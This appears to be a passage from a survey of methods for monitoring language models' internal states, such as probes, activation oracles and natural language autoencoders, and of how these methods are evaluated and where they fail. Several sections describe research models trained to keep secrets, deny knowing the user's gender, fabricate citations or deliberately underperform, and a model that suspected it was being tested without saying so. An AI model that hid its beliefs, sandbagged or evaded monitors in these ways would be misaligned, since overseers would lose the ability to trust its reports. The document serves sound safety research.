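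Larger probes can combine layers as well as tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a small transformer that reads six layers across the last question and reply. For most large models, the transformer did about as well as simple probes averaged over layers. But for Kimi K3, it detected agents working on hidden tasks with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the simple probes.

### Testing on held-out data

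The last step is to score examples that played no part in training. Transfer to new kinds of input needs a separate test, because the two halves of a random split will share quirks. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest, and nine of the ten reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. The probe trained on standard instruction pairs averaged only 0.689 across the same datasets.

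Test examples can also overlap with training examples in less obvious ways. Jayabahu trained probes to identify which instruction a model had received. Their AUROC was 0.989 to 1.000 when test and training examples came from the same episodes, and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the episodes and the instruction wordings were new. Some of the drop may have come from the smaller training set in the stricter test.

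The layer and prompt should also be chosen on a separate set of examples, because the best score among many probes partly reflects luck. Casademunt and colleagues tuned their methods for Chinese models using 10 questions on censored topics and tested them on 90 others. They also reproduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, which required no such search because its settings were already published. The reproduced probe separated honest from deceptive replies in role-playing scenarios with an AUROC of 0.963. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies. This independent result matches the original paper's, so a mistake in the original code is unlikely to explain the high scores.

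### Control tasks

A high score on new examples still does not show what information a probe uses. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised one version of this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe could do well by identifying the word and memorising its most common label.

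To measure how well a probe could memorise labels, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. For example, "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. ELMo could not have encoded these labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising the label for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

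| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also be misleading. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the gap between their accuracy on real and random labels was larger on the second, perhaps because it is easier to identify the word from the first layer.

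Critics have questioned what the control measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the language model itself had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table would solve the control task for every word seen in training. Another safeguard is to keep all the test words out of the training data, so that memorised labels are useless. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) did this with probes that count letters.

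High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe can still be detecting a different property of the activations that happens to have the same labels as the intended one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

### When two properties share the same labels

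Jayabahu built a game that isolates this problem. The prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so no letter is tied to either value. In the example below, the secret value is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1.

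| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | The secret value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | That value in the trial's code | K | L |
| Actual answer | The value the model reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Suppose an engineer trains a "truth probe" only on ally trials, reasoning that the model is honest there. The truth and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial, so a probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on the same activations and labels and would have the same weights. The training data can't determine which of the two the probe measures, and more ally trials would not help. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

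On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the truth, so the two interpretations make opposite predictions. If the probe ranks a pair of trials correctly for one label, it ranks them incorrectly for the other, so its AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, over three training runs. An AUROC of 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, so the same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival trials together, so that truth and the prescribed answer did not always match, they had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations. The low AUROC of the first probes therefore does not show that the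 model had learned to hide the truth.

Training on ally trials does not always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, and for them the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. What a probe learns to detect therefore depends on the model as well as the labels.

Jayabahu notes two limits on the comparison. First, the probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, against about 350 for the others, and their training data included labelled rival trials, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the labels. Second, the secret appears in the prompt, so the successful probes may read a copy of the input rather than anything the model computed. In a partial test of the second limit, the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial could read a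 stated value by layer 4, but for the inferred value they stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. Direct copying would not explain the delay, but the models in this version lied to rivals only some of the time.

Instruction pairs can suffer from the same problem. Their label records which instruction the model received, while the user wants to know whether the model lied. If both instructions appear equally often and the deceptive one calls for a lie, the two labels agree on a share of trials equal to

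γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. In Jayabahu's game, one Llama model lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. A perfectly obedient model gives 100%, and no probe trained on its answers could tell the two labels apart. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training replies are true statements that the researchers supplied, so they contain no lies for a probe to learn from.

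The AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 therefore show that the probe's score rises with deception in those tests, but not that it measures lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Jayabahu quotes, that the score depends partly on whether a scenario is related to deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained with the same instructions flagged a lot of innocent fiction. It also flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation.

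A probe should be trained on examples where the intended label disagrees with the other labels it could learn instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset does this for many conversations by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" after an honest or a false answer. "Yes" is a lie only after a false answer, and "no" only after an honest one, so neither the reply nor the honesty of the earlier answer predicts the label on its own. Suitable examples may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. In that case, an AUROC below 0.5 does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

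### Frozen and refitted probes

If researchers train a new probe for each prompt, model or stage of training they compare, a difference in scores may come from the probes instead of the activations.

Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals and gave them to the same Llama-3.1-8B model. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials with one version and froze its weights for the other 14, and also refitted a probe on each version's ally trials. The AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen one. For one version, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen one 0.986. The refitted probe's score alone would have suggested that this wording made the model hide the truth.

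A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated values to values that a model had to infer, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes trained on the new task reached 1.000, so the information was present but the original probes did not extract it.

Comparisons should therefore use the score of one frozen probe across all conditions, reported alongside the scores of refitted probes. The frozen score shows whether an existing monitor still works. If it falls while a refitted probe does well on examples where the competing labels differ, the monitor needs retraining, but the model has not necessarily lost or hidden the information.

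## Training a language model to describe activations in words

A probe can detect only the property its labels describe, so someone has to think of that property in advance. A language model is attractive as a monitor because it can put almost anything into words, but it has learned to process text rather than activations from the middle of a network.

### From untrained methods to LatentQA

Early methods worked around this problem without training anything. The logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger published in 2020, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. This produces a list of likely tokens rather than a description. *Patchscopes* (2024) treats the logit lens as one case of a general procedure, in which an engineer copies an activation from one prompt, inserts it at a chosen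 layer and position in a second prompt, and lets the model continue from there. The second prompt can ask for a description. *SelfIE* (2024) has a model describe its own activations this way.

These untrained methods recover little. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave several monitors the activation at the last token of a short text, then asked them about the text's gist and details. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1 and SelfIE scored 0.12. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, scored 0.48.

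LatentQA was one of the first methods to train a language model to describe activations in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes its training data as activations, questions and answers. A commercial language model writes an instruction for the monitored model, such as "talk like a pirate", along with a question and answer about the resulting behaviour. The monitored model processes the instruction, and a second model learns to answer the question from the monitored model's activations. The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction.

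### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues kept this basic design but trained on a much broader range of tasks. Their oracle starts as a copy of the monitored model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. For the film review mentioned earlier, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the three question marks after the layer number are the placeholders.

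The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the software then adds one of the copied activations:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the copied activation, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it to h. For example, with two-number activations h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), h has length 5, the rescaled v is (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). A copied activation of (0, 200) would give the same result. Rescaling allows the oracle to accept activations from different layers, whose lengths can vary a lot, but it discards any information in the length of v. The oracle's remaining layers then process the modified activations, and the oracle writes its answer.

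LatentQA replaces the activation at the placeholder instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the oracle's own activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training. Adding the rescaled activation solved this problem.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle must produce | Source of the right answer |
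| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | A description of the assistant's tone, for instance | The instruction |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Whether a statement is true, or a review negative | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the activations | The text itself |

Context prediction needs no human labels, so developers can produce as much training data for it as they like. The tokens to be predicted never overlap with those that supplied the activations.

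In all three tasks, the right answer comes from the text or the instruction, not from independent knowledge of the activation. Training therefore assumes that the monitored model represented the answer, and when it did not, the example rewards the describing model for guessing well.

Small choices in the training data also affect how well an oracle generalises. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the monitored model. For classification, they varied which of the last few tokens the activations came from, because oracles trained on a single position became brittle. Training took only about 10 hours on one high-end GPU for an eight-billion-parameter model.

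### Finding what a model was trained to hide

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information, including the hidden-word models described earlier. In a second test, the oracles identified the user's gender about 97% of the time in models trained to use this information but deny having it. In a third test, the monitored model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracles recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. A simple prompting technique that needs no access to activations did better than both.

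The choice of activations made a large difference. A single activation, from the marker that opens the assistant's turn, worked better than activations from the whole prompt for hidden words, but worse for the other secrets. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check which option works better for it, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend the whole prompt as a default.

They also used oracles to audit models trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. For each model, they subtracted the original model's activations on a harmless prompt from the retrained model's activations on the same prompt. They gave the difference to the oracle, and a second language model used the oracle's descriptions to investigate what the training had changed. The second model scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the topic of the training data but not to establish that the advice was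 harmful. An existing method that needed tuning for each task did equally well. Higher scores may not have been possible, since five of the six models behaved almost normally outside the topic they were trained on.

Training on all three kinds of data gave the best results in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test. Adding context prediction also improved most scores when the total number of examples stayed at 400,000, so the improvement did not come only from having more data.

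### Better questions for oracles

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the first oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently invented details when asked to be specific. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced some of these problems to the LatentQA questions. Many asked about details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations, which could teach an oracle to guess or answer vaguely.

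They replaced these questions with new ones based on the monitored model's own written reasoning. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. For example, if the monitored model is about to abandon its approach to a problem, the question might ask what it will try next.

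Bauer and colleagues measured each change on AObench, a set of tests they built for oracles, on which a score of 0 is chance. The original recipe scored 0.244. Adding only the new questions raised the score to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. Changing only the context prediction text, from web pages to text written by the monitored model, gave 0.274. Reading five neighbouring layers at once and doubling the strength of the inserted activation also helped. All four changes together gave 0.435.

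Bauer and colleagues describe the new oracles as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use. The oracles were less vague but still often invented details. Oracles trained on a single narrow task did not outperform linear probes. A probe is therefore the better choice for a known property with plenty of labelled examples, and it also takes less compute.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

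Oracles are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know. An NLA doesn't need such questions because its training target is the activation itself. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation into a description and a reconstructor that turns the description back into an activation. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried a good deal of information about it.

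In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, both parts start as copies of the monitored model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. One special token in the prompt stands for the activation, and the software replaces the numbers that normally represent this token with the activation multiplied by a constant.

The reconstructor contains only the monitored model's layers up to the one that supplied the activation. Its input is the description, placed inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map with an added constant converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The input does not include the original activation or the text that produced it.

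Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, after rescaling activations to length 1:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make this number easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A perfect reconstruction gives 1.

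#### The warm start

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the monitored model. Without further training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and ask Opus which features of each text a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a historical passage that ended with "Annals of the Jos", the summary included the need to complete the dynasty's name, Joseon. They then train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

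This stage usually brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. At first, the verbaliser's descriptions therefore imitate the guesses that a model makes about the monitored model's thinking when it has seen only the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The imitation remains visible throughout later training, as the verbaliser keeps writing short paragraphs under topic headings, in the style of the summaries.

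#### Why the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning

After the warm start, the two parts train together. The reconstructor's output changes smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can reduce the reconstruction error directly. The verbaliser's weights determine the probability of each word it writes, but once it has chosen the words, the error depends only on the text, and gradients cannot pass back through that choice to the weights.

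The solution is to reward descriptions that give a low reconstruction error. For the NLAs they trained on open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled a group of descriptions for each activation and scored each one by its error. Suppose four descriptions give errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.5. Training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbaliser helps keep the text readable.

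The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The descriptions also became more informative, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the accuracy of classifications based on the descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

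#### An independent version

*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes nearly the same method, developed independently. Its verbaliser had the architecture of an activation oracle, and the warm start used LatentQA questions and context prediction instead of summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions from which a second model could rebuild the activation.

Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on the same activations, and the probes did better on every task. With activations from the last token, a probe judged sentiment correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for another language model reading the descriptions. The gap was larger for arithmetic. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe could always read the first digit of the answer from the activation, but the digit appeared in only 52% of descriptions, and none gave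 the full answer correctly.

### What each kind of training rewards

Oracle training rewards answers that match the label, and the question can help the oracle guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" could have answered "yes" just because the question suggested it, and nobody would have known to ask that question. When the researchers turned their verbalisers into oracles, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the scores by about ten percentage points in either direction.

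An NLA receives no such cue, so an unexpected theme in its description is stronger evidence. But its loss rewards text only for helping the reconstructor, not for being true or readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Readable descriptions also contain false claims at a substantial rate.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is correct. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. For example, in Chalnev's results, the system used the description alone to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet for a word problem in which Alice gives Bob apples, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

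The loss can also fail to reward information that is true and useful, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show mathematically. When activations and reconstructions have length 1, the lowest average error for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of the activations that lead to that description. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the lowest possible error is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser gains nothing by providing it.

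Another weakness of both oracles and NLAs is that they use a capable language model, which can make its own inferences. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user without combining them. An oracle might infer from those clues that the user is Irish, and report this as though the monitored model had inferred it.

Both methods also require a lot of computation. Answering one question with an oracle takes more than producing the activation did. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

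### Attempts to train for faithfulness

Several groups changed the training in 2026 to make the reports more trustworthy. In AVPO, a system by Zhao and colleagues, one model tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text, which a person can also inspect.

The first model begins by learning to reproduce the text word for word. It then writes eight reconstructions for each activation, and an automatic score measures how well each one preserves the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. Zhao and colleagues use these scores to pair better reconstructions with worse ones, then train the model to make the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Training only on the better reconstructions helped very little.

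The table shows results on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of figures comes from the test on short texts described earlier. The other two come from 250 one-sentence patient summaries, a kind of text that was not in the training data.

| Monitor | Score on gist and details | Correct patient names | Invented patient names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation oracle | 0.42 | 1% | 99% |
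| LatentQA | 0.48 | 9% | 90% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.46 | 0% | 6% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.61 | 3% | 10% |

Preference training greatly improved the recovery of gist and details, but it also raised the share of highly repetitive reconstructions from under 1% to 28% and lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as with no information about the patient. It did not cause the drop in invented names, since the rate was already 6% before preference training began and rose slightly afterwards. The more likely cause is the separation of the two steps, because the second model can leave out a name that the reconstructed text doesn't contain.

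AVPO is also faithful only in a limited sense. Its training rewards agreement with the original text, so by design it reconstructs the input, whereas testers of oracles try to rule out answers produced that way. Reconstruction is useful for measuring how much of a text an activation preserves. But if the monitored model has misread the text, an ideal AVPO reconstruction would still match the text and would not reveal the mistake.

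Lek and colleagues changed the NLA's reward instead. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and learns to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might lie halfway between "right" and "up". The reconstructor can then use the description "horizontal" to identify the original as "right", so the description earns a reward that the usual loss would not give.

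On three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as a standard NLA's for classifying the text, and the text supported more of their claims. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The check is strict in that it also counts a claim as unsupported when it correctly describes something the model inferred but the text does not imply.

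Rewarding the verbaliser directly for grounded claims has worked less well. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* counts a claim as grounded if replacing it with a false alternative makes the reconstruction worse. Two methods of training a verbaliser to make grounded claims raised the training score, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbaliser had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed how the score counted them.

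The same study got better results by changing the monitored model. Its method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers while the monitored model trains, so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. In small artificial tasks, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they did so 44–46% of the time, compared with a near-zero rate without RECAP. Probes could read the chosen facts reliably, so the verbaliser caused much of the remaining failure. RECAP also requires control over the monitored model's training and a list of the facts that matter. Needing that list removes the main advantage of a description that needs no question, which is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for.

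## Finding cases where the true internal state is known

Researchers want to monitor internal states that they cannot observe, but they can only test a monitor on states that they already know. Some properties are easy to know, such as the language of a sentence that the researcher gives the model. Beliefs and intentions are harder, because the model's output may not reveal them. To test monitors for these, researchers have to build cases where independent evidence establishes the state, and every known way of doing so has a weakness.

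### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that finding cases where the true internal state is known is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception. A system deceives strategically when it tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Researchers need clearly deceptive and clearly honest examples to test a detector. Smith and colleagues think the field lacks them because whether an example is deceptive depends on what the model believes and wants.

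A distinction adapted from research on animals separates strategic deception from other misleading behaviour. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, which makes the bluff strategic. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. To find out, a tester can vary what the target of the deception believes and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it is probably acting out of habit.

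Observers can usually guess what an animal wants, so its actions are evidence of what it believes. A language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are further statements, so observers may have no evidence of which of two contradictory statements it believes.

One of their case studies comes from an early version of a lie-detection benchmark. The model receives a multiple-choice question about modifying a virus. The user says that a correct answer will help them build a bioweapon and a wrong one will make the project fail, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. The benchmark labels a wrong answer as deceptive if the model answers correctly without the threat. Smith and colleagues gave the question to Gemma 3 27B, which often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.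 A model that wanted to fool the user would have kept quiet about this. Gemma may instead have been looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to give a letter. It may also have meant to deceive the user but been unable to suppress the disclaimer. Other models may react differently.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen until they questioned it at length and presented convincing evidence. When the instructions said to *pretend* to be Qwen, telling it to stop roleplaying was enough to make it drop the claim. They conclude that the first set of instructions probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

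Hollinsworth and colleagues instead target believed falsehoods, which still requires evidence of the belief. Other researchers label a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. These labels are sound for current models, but because every positive example contains an explicit plan, a detector that only recognised talk of deception would get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they point out that nobody can currently test this.

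### Models that keep a secret word

A tester can avoid arguments about intent by choosing a simpler hidden state, such as a secret word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues based a test on the board game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word from a list of common English nouns.

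Another language model wrote the training conversations, which lasted three to five turns. The assistant gave hints, and the user either guessed wrongly or asked for another hint. The secret word never appeared in the conversations or the prompt, so each copy had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give. The copies also learned not to confirm a correct guess. When the researchers asked directly for the word, no copy revealed it.

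The tester can compare a monitor's report with the word. Karvonen and colleagues ran the secret-keeping models on prompts that tried to extract the word, collected activations from the whole prompt, and asked an oracle one direct question about them. They wrote two versions of the question and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. The 21% success rate reported earlier comes from this test. Almost any common noun could be the secret, so few of those successes can have been lucky guesses. The similar test for a user's gender is less demanding because a guess is right half the time.

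One weakness of the task is that the hints reveal a lot about the secret word. When Cywiński and colleagues showed them to a different model with no access to activations, it named the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the secret-keeping models. The best method that read internal states reached 75%, even though it could offer five candidates per attempt. A monitor given activations from a conversation full of hints could also infer the word from those hints.

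Prompts that lead the model to refuse avoid the hints, but a model can refuse to reveal its secret without representing the secret at that moment, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) point out in a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The tester knows what the model has learned, but not whether a particular activation encodes it. Some of the oracle's failures may therefore occur because the secret is absent from the activation, while others may be real omissions, like those of the oracle that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on a secret-keeping model.

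The follow-up also supports the suspicion that training only on the game makes the secret unusually easy to read. In an earlier draft, the training data left out ordinary chat, and methods for reading activations looked unrealistically effective. The researchers also applied the same methods to the original model, which had no secret. The results did not help identify the word, so the useful signal came from the training.

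To check that the models had learned their secrets, Cywiński and colleagues asked them to give hints about a word of their choice. The models chose the secret word about as consistently as the original model did when its prompt contained the secret. This shows that the secret shapes the models' behaviour, but a model could produce the right hints out of habit, without knowledge of the secret.

### Model organisms with checked beliefs

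A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden property, such as a secret word. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The strongest case was the model trained to know its user's gender and deny it, but in new situations, the version that should have treated the user as female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

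The three researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a more basic fault in the bioweapon questions. The answer key may be wrong for some of them, in which case a correct answer can be labelled a lie. An automated checker disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest.

They then built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before replying. The hidden behaviours included knowing the user's gender, inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote instructions describing it and collected the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. After another model made small corrections, they trained the organism on the corrected responses without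 the instructions.

These organisms state the belief in their reasoning but deny it in their replies. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one organism reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information.

Cooney and colleagues checked the beliefs by discarding every response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. The organisms had trained on such reasoning and might have learned to write it without relying on it, so the researchers also set tasks unlike the training data, where the belief was relevant but the question did not mention it. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new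 problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. A firm belief would not necessarily produce 100%, since some of the questions have good answers that do not depend on it.

The researchers tested four lie detectors:

- A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- A new probe that asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer.
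- A classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions and does not read activations.
- A language model that judges the written reasoning and the reply.

The first tests used prompted lies, in which instructions led a model to give false answers to trivia questions that it normally answered correctly. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 with a general capability score. The trend has clear exceptions. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model, and 0.82 on the far smaller Qwen 3.5 4B. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of lies and honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

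Lies that came from training were much harder to detect. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the instruction probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, which shows that some signal remained and that the instruction probe's near-chance accuracy was partly due to a badly placed threshold.

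To test whether training caused these failures, Cooney and colleagues prompted an original Qwen model to know the user's gender and deny it. The instruction probe and the unrelated questions again scored at or near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

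The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the selection of examples favoured it. Verifying a lie requires evidence that the model believes the opposite, and the researchers took that evidence from the written reasoning. An organism that also hid its belief there would therefore have been excluded from the test. Any set of verified lies similarly includes only those that some method can already detect. The results are also weak evidence about lies that a model picks up in ordinary training, because these organisms learned to lie by imitating a model that was following instructions.

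### Raising and lowering the state

When nobody can establish what a model believes, a tester can still change the circumstances in a way that should make a particular belief more or less likely, then check whether the monitor's report changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to check their finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without mentioning it.

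The researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation. They flagged a transcript if at least one of its descriptions was judged positive. When two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, they agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of them.

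The first of their three manipulations compared tests with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated this 4% rate as the approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested.

For the second manipulation, they recorded activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and on a matched control prompt. They then either added the difference between the two to the model's activations at every layer or subtracted it. Adding it raised the rate of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

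The third was the realistic rewriting mentioned earlier, which covered 11 evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate did not rise on any of the 11, but several decreases were small enough to be noise.

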